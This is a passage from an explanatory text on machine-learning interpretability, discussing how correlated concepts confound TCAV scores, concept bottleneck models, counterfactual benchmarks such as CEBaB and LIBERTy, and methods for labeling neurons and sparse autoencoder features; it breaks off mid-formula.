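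Ramaswamy and colleagues then built TCAV vectors for 32 concepts from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Most of the vectors detected their concept well within their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused the mismatch. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences between the vectors cannot be facts about how it works.

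They advise choosing probe images that resemble the model's training data. This avoids explaining a hockey arena with pictures that contain no ice rinks. It doesn't remove confounding, because such images also share the training data's associations. If 90% of the horizontal bars in the training data are red, a set of bars with the same proportion would be ideal by this standard, but it would also tend to make colour look important.

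Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the model could have used the concepts at all. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When they trained simple classifiers to recognize each of these, all five turned out to be harder to recognize than a bathroom. Across the whole set of concepts, the median recognition score was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. A network is unlikely to identify bathrooms by first finding screen doors if it is much worse at finding screen doors. This argument is weaker when a network combines many unreliable clues, since the combination can be more accurate than any one of them. It is still a cheap warning sign, and the researchers propose using only concepts that are easy to learn. (They also recommend using no more than 32 concepts, for the sake of human readers.)

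### Models that predict the concepts first

The first part of a *concept bottleneck model* turns an image into a list of named concept values, such as "black bill", and the second part uses only that list to predict the answer, such as the species of bird. A user who notices a wrong value can correct it and get a new answer. The named values determine the answer, so the explanation is correct by design in this respect, but a value's name may not match what the value measures in the image.

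In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, it did so even when the whole head was missing. This was possible because the training images were labelled with the concepts they showed, but not with their locations. If most birds of a certain shape have black bills, the model can get "black bill" right by recognizing the shape.

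The researchers then varied the correlation between concepts in artificial training images of solid shapes. One pair was the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball with flat faces). They tested each model on new images in which the two shapes appeared independently. The models always recognized the torus well, but their accuracy on the icosphere began to drop when the training correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation if there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The value named "icosphere" had apparently become a second torus detector. Results differed for other pairs, and with cubes and spheres the model learned neither shape properly.

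As with other shortcuts, an ordinary test set doesn't reveal this fault. Heidemann and colleagues propose removing the concept from images where the model correctly detected it and counting how often the prediction changes to "absent". Where removal is impractical, they compare the model's accuracy on images that show both correlated concepts or neither with its accuracy on images that show only one. In the bird data, this gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs.

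In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used black patches to hide parts of the birds. Hiding the part a concept describes changed the model's value for that concept by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. The researchers attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the head or body.

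Their theorem shows how little a model may need to see of a concept. Suppose a model already knows s other facts about an image, and each of them, when true, predicts the hidden concept with an error of at most α. Suppose also that each is true in at least a share β of the images. Then some rule predicts the concept from these facts alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if they occur independently. With five clues that each hold in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. A concept predictor could reach 92% accuracy without using any pixel of the thing it names.

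Raman and colleagues object to a model inferring the colour of a hidden tail, though this may seem sensible because a birdwatcher would do the same. They argue that the concept values then no longer explain the decision, because they have become detached from what they name. The objection matters most to a user who reads "black tail" as an observation. If the bird had an unusual tail colour, the model might output the usual one, and the user would miss the detail they needed.

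This can also happen without correlation. Raman and colleagues trained models on triangles and squares whose positions gave no information about each other. The standard design passed the masking test, with changes of 0.500 for relevant patches and 0.052 for irrelevant ones. Two newer designs failed, and for one of them the changes were 0.380 and 0.355. More varied training data helps on both artificial and real images because it contains more combinations of concepts. Heidemann and colleagues had some success giving extra weight to training images that show only one of two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%.

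### How much do the safeguards help?

Kim and colleagues present TCAV partly as a way to explore hypotheses, and a confounded score can still suggest something worth checking. They applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a fairly high grade 1 score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, which suggested a possible influence on the model's grading. The model also often rated grade 1 as grade 2, which was some separate evidence for that influence. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

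The original method also includes a statistical test, because even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test correctly removed it.

This protects against accidents in the choice of random pictures, but not against confounding. Schnoor and colleagues' formulas show why. Collecting more examples makes the vector vary less from one run to the next, but its expected value stays the same. In the street images, every repetition would produce a vector close to (0.8, 1), because bicycles remain more common in the pictures with cars. The false score for "car" would pass the test easily. (Schnoor and colleagues also show that someone can manipulate a vector deliberately to change the scores.)

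Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing scores at several layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to count towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although both layers encoded the concept well. They measured such conflicts with a consistency score, which is 1 if the direction of influence is the same at every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and for 14% of those they tried on an ImageNet classifier. An analyst who used a single layer would have missed these conflicts. Agreement between layers is less informative than conflict, as the melanoma scores showed.

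Better comparison pictures can reduce the confounding. If the street images without cars contained bicycles as often as the images with cars, the bicycle part of the two averages would cancel. The vector would be (0, 1), and the bicycle model's sensitivity to it would be zero. Kim and colleagues' *relative* concept vectors similarly compare stripes with dots and meshes rather than with random pictures, which tends to remove whatever the textures have in common. The analyst still has to know which associated feature to balance and have enough pictures that contain it without the concept.

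Kim and colleagues' own test of TCAV shows that it can work well with carefully built examples. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV scores closely matched the results for cabs and cucumbers. For the caption concepts, they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so a "cab" caption vector could not pick up the look of a cab. When 50 people tried to answer the same question from heatmaps of influential pixels, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

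Newer methods don't need named examples. They search the activations for recurring directions, estimate how important each one is, and leave people to recognize the concept from sample pictures. Researchers often test these explanations by recomputing the model's output from the explanation and checking how well the result matches the original. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) examined whether existing tests could detect a bad explanation. They started with a perfect one and replaced its importance values, or everything in it, with random numbers.

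One earlier test still gave a perfect result after the importance values were randomized, because it never used them. Another used an extra network, trained to connect the explanation to the output. This network reproduced the model's top answer 9.0% of the time with the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time with the fully random one. The matches in the random case apparently came from the extra network rather than the explanation.

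Kumar and Ahuja's replacement measure requires no further training. It multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its stated importance, adds up the results, and compares the sums with the model's scores for all classes. When they randomized the importance values, the top answer still matched 97.5% of the time, but the correlation between the two rankings of the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13. A test that checked only the top answer would have missed most of the damage. By the new measure, many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful.

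The measure covers only the final layer, and its calculation doesn't use the concepts' names. An explanation of the bicycle model could therefore reproduce every output exactly and still be wrong, if the person who looked at the sample pictures labeled its one important direction "car".

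## How can the effect of one concept be measured when concepts occur together?

To find out whether a street classifier uses cars, someone has to change the cars and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues could make this kind of change to their artificial bars because they controlled the program that drew them and could recolour a bar without moving it. Few concepts are this easy to isolate. No single setting turns a man in a photograph into a woman or makes the service in a restaurant review friendly. Researchers therefore edit the input, have another model generate a changed version, look for a similar example that already differs in the concept, or erase the concept from the activations. With all of these methods, associated features can vary along with the concept.

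### Editing the input

The simplest way to change a concept in a text is to replace a few words, but this always changes the wording as well as the concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased one sentence of each question, 14.1% of the answers changed. The model was sensitive to wording, so the changes after the gender swap can't be attributed to gender alone.

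Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical models, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The comparison doesn't rule out every effect, since a gender effect remained clear in a different task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies. Counting changed answers is a crude measure, because gender swaps that always push answers the same way would matter more than paraphrases that push them in all directions, even if both changed answers equally often. The researchers therefore also estimate the direction of the effect.

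Deleting a concept is riskier than replacing it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if someone removes a patient's race from a question, the model may still infer it from the patient's name. Changing "Black" to "White" reduces this problem because the model can use the stated race, although the name may then be unusual for a White patient.

### Generating a changed version

For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, with the class and the concept as separate inputs. They could then draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's scores. They tested this on bathroom and shower pictures after pasting an object into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. Direct editing gave an effect of 0.694, and the generated pairs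 gave 0.651. A variant that compared each real picture with a generated counterpart gave only 0.345.

The autoencoder learns from data in which the same concepts occur together, so when it is asked to add a bicycle to an image, it may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested the method by giving images a random dummy label that should have no effect, and it estimated the effect at 0.003. But a random label has no associated features, so passing this check doesn't show that the generator can add a bicycle without adding a car.

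A more recent image generator fails to separate concepts that occur together. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), changing a celebrity's face to "male" also removed the makeup, and the generator failed to add beards to women because its training data contained hardly any bearded women. A classifier that responds only to makeup would therefore appear to respond to gender.

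Language models also make unintended changes when they rewrite text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score language models' answers during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. They therefore rewrite each text twice, for example turning a negative review positive and then negative again. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels out.

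They prove that this works if the side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the other properties. A rewriter that made every positive version longer would violate the first assumption, and the effect of length would be mistaken for an effect of sentiment. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, used sparse autoencoder features to generate texts that differ in a chosen property. They too found that a plain comparison gives a significantly biased estimate, because a text contains both the chosen property and others that occur with it, and they add a statistical correction.

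### Matching and erasing

*Matching* uses only existing inputs. To estimate the car's effect in a picture of a car and a bicycle, the analyst looks for a picture with a bicycle but no car. The bicycle model scores both pictures 1, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. This works only if the measure of similarity takes bicycles into account. Of the 500 street images without a car, 450 also have no bicycle, so a match chosen without regard to bicycles will usually be one of those. The analyst would then attribute the effect of the missing bicycle to the car. Matching therefore assumes that the similarity measure captures every associated feature the model uses, and that the data contain suitable matches.

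*Erasure* removes the concept from the activations and compares the model's output before and after. In a simple version, the analyst finds a concept vector and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. The "car" vector from the two-activation example was (0.8, 1), with bicycles first and cars second. An image with a bicycle and no car has activations (1, 0). Subtracting the part along the "car" vector leaves about (0.61, −0.49), so the bicycle model's score falls from 1 to 0.61, even though the model ignores cars and the image doesn't contain one.

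Feder and colleagues try to isolate the effect of one concept by training a copy of the language model to forget it while retaining other concepts that the analyst lists as controls. They found that an erasure method without such controls tends to overestimate effects, but their own method protects only the concepts on the list.

### A benchmark of edited restaurant reviews

For years, nobody could tell which of these approaches worked best on real text, because there were no known effects to compare the estimates with. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provided some by having crowd workers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and all else the same. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Researchers could then give a model both versions of a review and measure how much the model's predicted rating changed.

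Most of the explanation methods tested, including TCAV, failed to beat a simple form of matching. This method replaced the edited text with another customer's review that had the same combination of good and bad aspects.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found that rewriting text was more accurate than matching. They asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review while holding the confounding ones fixed. The average error was 0.30 to 0.32, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.52 for their best matching method and 0.58 to 0.70 for the others. Averaging over several rewrites or matches improved every method.

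### LIBERTy: texts from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the human editors with a simulation. They drew a causal graph showing which concepts influence which, and gave each concept an equation. In the CV-screening task, the simulation works as follows.

1. It draws an applicant's gender, race and age at random.
2. It calculates education from these three plus random noise, then work experience from age and education, and so on through socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates to the applicant's quality.
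3. It picks a persona (a job, a motivation, a family anecdote) and a template based on a real personal statement.
4. GPT-4o writes the personal statement from all this, set to give the same text whenever it gets the same instructions.

To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and keep the persona, the template and every random draw the same. They recalculate whatever depends on that concept, and GPT-4o writes the statement again. A second task uses interviews with nurses to predict workplace violence, and a third uses forum posts about symptoms to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Each has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, averaging more than 300 words per text.

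The team explained five models: three smaller ones trained on the tasks (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two given only instructions (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, so the effect of a concept is a list of changes in those probabilities. *Error distance* averages three measures of how far the estimated list is from the one the counterfactual text produces, and 0 is a perfect score.

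*Order-faithfulness* builds on Gat and colleagues' criterion that an explanation should rank one concept above another only if the first has the larger effect. Suppose that a master's degree raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.3 and a certificate raises it by 0.1. An explanation that assigns them 0.9 and 0.2 still ranks them correctly, even though both numbers are wrong. The score is the share of such comparisons that are correct, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

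| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
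| Erasure (disease task, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptShap, uses TCAV's concept vectors to rank concepts by overall importance. It ordered 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the task, while the best matching method ordered 78% to 88% correctly.

That method's error averaged 0.34, but it was 0.16 when the explained model was DeBERTa and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. The network that chose the matches was also a DeBERTa trained to predict the same answers, so in the first case it was close to a copy of the explained model. An auditor of a large commercial model should expect an error closer to 0.48.

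Toker and colleagues list the three most important concepts for one model in each task. Every method shown missed at least one of the true top three in at least one task. The best matching method named all three symptoms in the disease case. But in GPT-4o's CV screening, it named age instead of race as the third most important concept, so a discrimination audit based on it would have started with the wrong attribute.

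### Why did rewriting win one test and lose the other?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each benchmark treats as the right answer. In CEBaB, people made the reference texts by editing reviews, and a language model edits short reviews in much the same way, so a low error may show only that it imitates human editors well. In LIBERTy, the reference follows the simulation's equations. The rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to guess how an applicant's education would differ if her gender were different, whereas matched texts came from the simulation itself and so reflected the equations without guessing.

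This explanation suits the CV task better than the disease task. In the disease task, only two of the seven symptoms, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, influence another symptom, so for the other five, a small edit that leaves the rest of the post unchanged should be nearly right. Yet rewriting did worst on the disease task, with an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch. In one of the paper's example pairs, the simulation changed only the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions that she has led teams, unlike the original. If a screening model gives weight to leadership, that mention would change its output, and LIBERTy would record the change as an effect of socioeconomic status.

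By the benchmark's own definition this is not an error, since GPT-4o's writing habits are part of the process that generates the data. (The researchers call their references "silver" because that process is synthetic.) But it means that the two benchmarks measure different effects. The crowd workers' edits in CEBaB change one aspect of a text and leave the rest as it was, which is the kind of counterfactual needed to check whether a model reacts to the word "woman". LIBERTy's texts show what a different applicant would have written in the simulated world, so they are the kind needed to predict how a change in the applicants would alter the model's decisions.

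Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful whenever the approximations produce, on average, the same predictions as the true counterfactuals. LIBERTy shows how much this guarantee depends on that condition.

The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. On the CV task, the prompt the team later used everywhere reached an order-faithfulness of 0.54, while another reached 0.58. Using the better prompt would have narrowed the gap to matching but not closed it.

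### Gender in the CV task

In the simulated job market, gender influences an applicant's quality only indirectly, through education. Education influences quality both directly and through experience, volunteering and certificates. Being male adds 0.4 to the number that the simulation rounds to an education level. This raises some applicants by one level, say from a bachelor's to a master's degree, and doesn't change the level of others.

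The *total effect* of a concept includes every change that results from changing it. The *direct effect* is what remains when the concepts in between, here education and those that depend on it, stay fixed. Suppose a screening model reads only the applicant's education and experience. If the simulation turns a female applicant into a male one, some of the counterfactual statements will mention a higher degree, and the model will score them higher. Gender therefore has a total effect on the model's scores but no direct effect. If a second model also adds points for the word "man", gender has both effects on its scores. An auditor can tell the two models apart by changing the stated gender and leaving the qualifications alone. Gat and colleagues describe the same step for rewriting with a language model, where the intermediate concepts are added to those the model must hold fixed.

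LIBERTy's gender counterfactuals measure the total effect of gender, which matters when interpreting its findings about bias. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's probabilities when gender changes. The sum was 0.208 for GPT-4o and between 0.361 and 0.432 for the three trained models, compared with 0.369 for quality in the simulation. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's low sensitivity to demographic concepts reflects deliberate training against bias.

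This could simply be because a model that gives education less weight will pass on less of the effect of gender. GPT-4o's sensitivity to education was also about half of the simulation's value (0.679 compared with 1.357). In the workplace violence task, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race. None of these scores measures how it treats the word "woman" when the qualifications are equal.

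The distinction also matters for calling a feature a *proxy*. Suppose an audit finds that gender has a total effect on a hiring model but no direct effect, and that the model relies strongly on education. This result doesn't establish that education stands in for gender. In the simulated job market it does not, because education raises quality for men and women alike, and a model would have reason to use it even if both groups had the same education on average. The name of a women's college, as in the Amazon hiring tool, could produce the same audit result while giving no information about the applicant's ability.

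One way to tell these apart is to check whether the feature still predicts quality among applicants of the same gender. Education does in the simulation. A feature that doesn't fits the label "proxy" much better. An employer may still object to the differences between men and women that education passes on, but that is an objection to the total effect, and it would be wrong to call the use of education a hidden use of gender.

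### What the simulation leaves out

LIBERTy has known effects because its texts describe an invented world, but GPT-4o sometimes left out details of that world when writing them. Human checkers found 94.2% of the specified concept values in the texts they read, but only 84.7% in the CV task. If a statement never mentions the applicant's new socioeconomic status, a model has little basis for responding to the change.

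The causal graphs are assumptions too. Toker and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for comparing explanation methods, since an explanation has to be faithful to the model and not to the world. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the graph determines what else changes along with gender, so the same model would have a different total effect under a different graph. An auditor who uses a total effect from such a simulation is therefore also accepting its assumptions about the job market.

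The simulation also makes matching easier than it would be with real applicants. It draws personas and templates independently of the applicant's other properties, so nothing outside the list of concepts is systematically associated with those concepts. Real applicants differ in many unlisted ways that correlate with gender or education, and if a matching method misses one of these differences, its estimate for the concept under study will include the effect of that difference.

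Some concepts can't be changed alone, even in principle. Feder and colleagues note that if someone deletes a politician's name from an article, a classifier could probably still tell from the rest of the text whom the article is about. Replacing the politician properly would mean also changing the topics, the other people mentioned and perhaps the adjectives. The politician therefore has no single effect with everything else held fixed, and an estimate is meaningful only if the analyst lists what was allowed to change.

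## Why do labels for neurons and features name the surrounding scene or a lookalike?

An analyst who measures the effect of cars on a classifier has already chosen the concept, but one who labels a unit (a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature) has to find out what it responds to. Nearly all methods start with the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and base the label on what they have in common. But these inputs may share much more than the thing that activates the unit.

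### From strong examples to a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labeled units in image classifiers with a fixed vocabulary of 1,197 concepts. They used a collection of images with markings that show where each concept appears. For each unit k, they kept only the image positions with the top 0.5% of its activations. Write M_k for these positions and L_c for the positions marked with concept c. The concept's score is the overlap divided by the combined area, with both added up over the images:

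IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The unit gets the concept with the highest score as its label, as long as the score exceeds 0.04. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 positions, they need to share only 8 to pass this low threshold, because 8/192 is about 0.042.

Comparing positions helps tell a bicycle from a car parked next to it, but it helps less in telling a spider from the web it sits on, or with scenes and textures, which the collection marks only for whole images.

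CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, two later methods that *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own, do not use marked positions. CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and phrases in the same space, so that a picture lies close to phrases that suit it. CLIP-Dissect picks the entry in a word list that best matches the unit's activating images, but a picture of a spider on its web is close to both "spider" and "web". MILAN uses a captioning model, trained on human descriptions, to describe the activating images in free text.

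A second language model usually labels the units in a language model by reading passages that activate them, as in Bills and colleagues' 2023 work on neurons. The label's score is the correlation between the actual activations and those the second model predicts from the label, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).

### When the right word is missing

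Bau and colleagues warn that a unit won't score well if its concept is missing from their collection. It may also get the label of a lookalike. Their method labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had labeled it "horizontal lines". They treat these as two descriptions of the same thing, but window blinds should activate a detector of horizontal lines and not a crosswalk detector.

Crowd workers also rated the labels for units that people could interpret. In the last of five layers, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues explain that the vocabulary of colours and textures covered only a minority of these early units.

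LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for labels beyond its starting vocabulary. A language model proposes a new label based on the best ones so far, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The label's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. LINE repeats this process ten times, then tries to summarize the best labels. For one unit in a scene classifier, the best starting label was "pool table", which scored 0.88, ahead of "dumbbell" and "barbell". In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. On average, 25% of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

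A higher score still doesn't show what activates the unit, because a generated picture of weightlifting may also show a gym, a bench and a muscular person. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured how well each label predicted a unit's activations on ordinary images. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods they compared, but it was only about 0.05. The correlation may be low partly because the test uses a rough measure of how well an image matches a label. Even so, a label can name something that strongly activates a unit but accounts for very little of its activity on ordinary images.

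### When the examples share the wrong thing

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that earlier methods labeled "spider" or "garden spider". Spiders appear in almost all the images that activate it most. But generated pictures of spiders activate it only weakly, and the image with the fifth-highest activation shows a web with no spider, so "spider web" is the better label. Similarly, an earlier method labeled a palm detector "resort area" because palms in photographs often stand in resorts.

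Suppose a unit detects bicycles, and 90% of the images that activate it most strongly also contain a car. If a labeling model is given nine of these images, there is a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance that all nine contain a car. "Car" then fits the examples as well as "bicycle" does. With 30 images the chance falls to about 4%, but the extra images help little if the method averages the images' embeddings, because a few images without cars hardly change the average.

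Bouanani and colleagues add *contrast images*, which resemble the activating images but activate the unit weakly. For each of the 30 strongest images, they use CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than its average. For the web detector, the contrast images showed insects and spiders without webs. They serve the same purpose as the street images that contain only one of the two objects, but nobody has to mark the objects beforehand.

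An earlier method, FALCON, also used contrast images. It described them separately from the images that activated the neuron and deleted any label that applied to both sets, even if the label was partly right. Only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for an explanation.

The new method uses contrast twice. First, a vision-language model takes nine activating images and nine contrast images and generates three labels for what appears only in the activating images. In a test on 200 units, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 with the activating images alone. For all but one of the models that Bouanani and colleagues tried, the labels also predicted the units' activations better, by more than 18% in the best case.

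The second use is in choosing among the candidate labels. Let φ(x⁺) be the embedding of an activating image and φ(x⁻) the embedding of its contrast image, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted embedding is

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The angle brackets stand for the similarity of the two images. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their shared content to subtract. The method adds up the adjusted embeddings of all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly. It then picks the label whose embedding best matches the total.

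In a constructed example with one pair of images, embeddings have one direction for webs and one for spiders. A photograph of a large spider on its web has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so "web" scores 0.6 and "spider" scores 0.8. The contrast image, a spider on a leaf, has the embedding (0, 1). The similarity between the two embeddings is 0.8, and subtracting all the shared content (γ = 1) from the first leaves (0.6, 0), so "web" still scores 0.6 but "spider" scores 0.

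Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on 200 neurons from each of two image classifiers and 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders. For each neuron or feature, they generated pictures of its label and measured its average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on real images.

| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | Contrastive projection | The same, with contrast-based labels added |
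|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 neurons | 35.3 | 36.2 | 34.6 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 neurons | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| Autoencoder features (Top-K) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Autoencoder features (standard) | 29.0 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.3 |

The new method extends SemanticLens, so SemanticLens is the best comparison for the effect of contrast. Across all the vocabularies tested, the new method scored 14% higher than SemanticLens, 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect and 11% higher than Linear Explanations.

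Linear Explanations did better on a different measure, the correlation between a unit's activations on real images and how well those images match the label. With the basic vocabulary, its correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the new method. It fits its labels to the whole range of activations, so it is better suited to describing what a unit does on ordinary images. The new method is better at finding something that activates the unit strongly.

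### How contrast can remove the true concept

The methods that used only activating images correctly labeled a feature that responded to elephants, but contrastive projection labeled it "elephant tree", the name of a plant. The contrast images showed other animals in the same habitat, so subtracting them removed much of the information that an elephant is an animal.

We can extend the constructed example to reproduce this. One direction stands for animals in a savanna and another for what is peculiar to elephants. The elephant photograph and the word "elephant" are both (0.8, 0.6), and a zebra photograph is (1, 0). The embedding of "elephant tree" is 0 in the animal direction and 0.7 in the elephant direction because of its name. It also has a plant component that doesn't matter here.

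| Shared content subtracted | "Spider" | "Web" | "Elephant" | "Elephant tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Half (γ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| All (γ = 1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Subtracting half gives both units the right label here, and it also correctly labeled the real feature "African elephant". But no single setting is best everywhere. Subtracting everything scored highest for the ResNet-50 neurons, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose γ. The method assumes that whatever the two images share is incidental. The spider was incidental for the web detector, but the content shared by the elephant detector's images was part of the concept. Subtracting all of it to avoid an associated feature produced a wrong label with similar wording.

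Contrast images can also leave it unclear what activates a unit. Suppose a unit responds only to cats in cartons, and all its contrast images show cats without cartons. These images show that a cat isn't enough to activate the unit, but not whether a carton is. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the method may label such a unit "carton". Testing the unit on pictures of empty cartons would show whether a carton alone activates it.

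The problem grows in specialized collections, where all the images look alike. For 64 features of a skin-cancer model, the activating and contrast images had an average similarity of 0.96, so subtracting all the shared content shrinks an embedding from length 1 to about 0.28. With the eight diagnoses as the only labels, full subtraction gave a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. After the researchers added contrast-based labels, subtracting half of the shared content gave the best result, 0.25, slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.23.

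Contrast images corrected one error in this collection. Several methods labeled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", a type of magnified picture normally used for hair and scalp. The contrast images were close-ups of the same type, so the type of picture could not be what activated the feature, and the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

### Coffee, coffins and the word "wait"

Lookalikes in text often share letters. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit may respond to a piece of a word rather than the word's meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee.

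The feature they examined most closely, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fits its label well. It activates on "coffee", "espresso" and coffee terms in German and Japanese. A different feature, in a later layer, is labeled "references to coffee" but also activates on coffins. It responds to the token "coff", whichever word the token begins. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "Morocco" similarly responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

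The labeling procedure could easily miss that the trigger is the string "coff" and not coffee itself. In ordinary text "coff" is usually the start of "coffee", so most of the passages with the strongest activations would be about coffee. The mistake would barely lower the label's score, because few test passages would mention a coffin.

Other labels were wrong because of context. A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" activated after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. These are hand-picked cases from one model, so they don't show how common such errors are.

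*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides rates for one ambitious label, "reasoning". Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with texts that contain no reasoning, then selecting the features that activate much more on the solutions. This method also uses contrast, but the texts differ in style as well as in reasoning, since step-by-step solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let".

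Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For each remaining candidate, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer did. No feature met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These texts differed in too many ways, unlike the elephant's contrast images, which were too similar to the activating ones.

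They also explain why a feature itself, and not just its label, might capture the cue word. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for the total strength of its active features. Suppose that reasoning text produces the activations

h = a·v₁ + b·g

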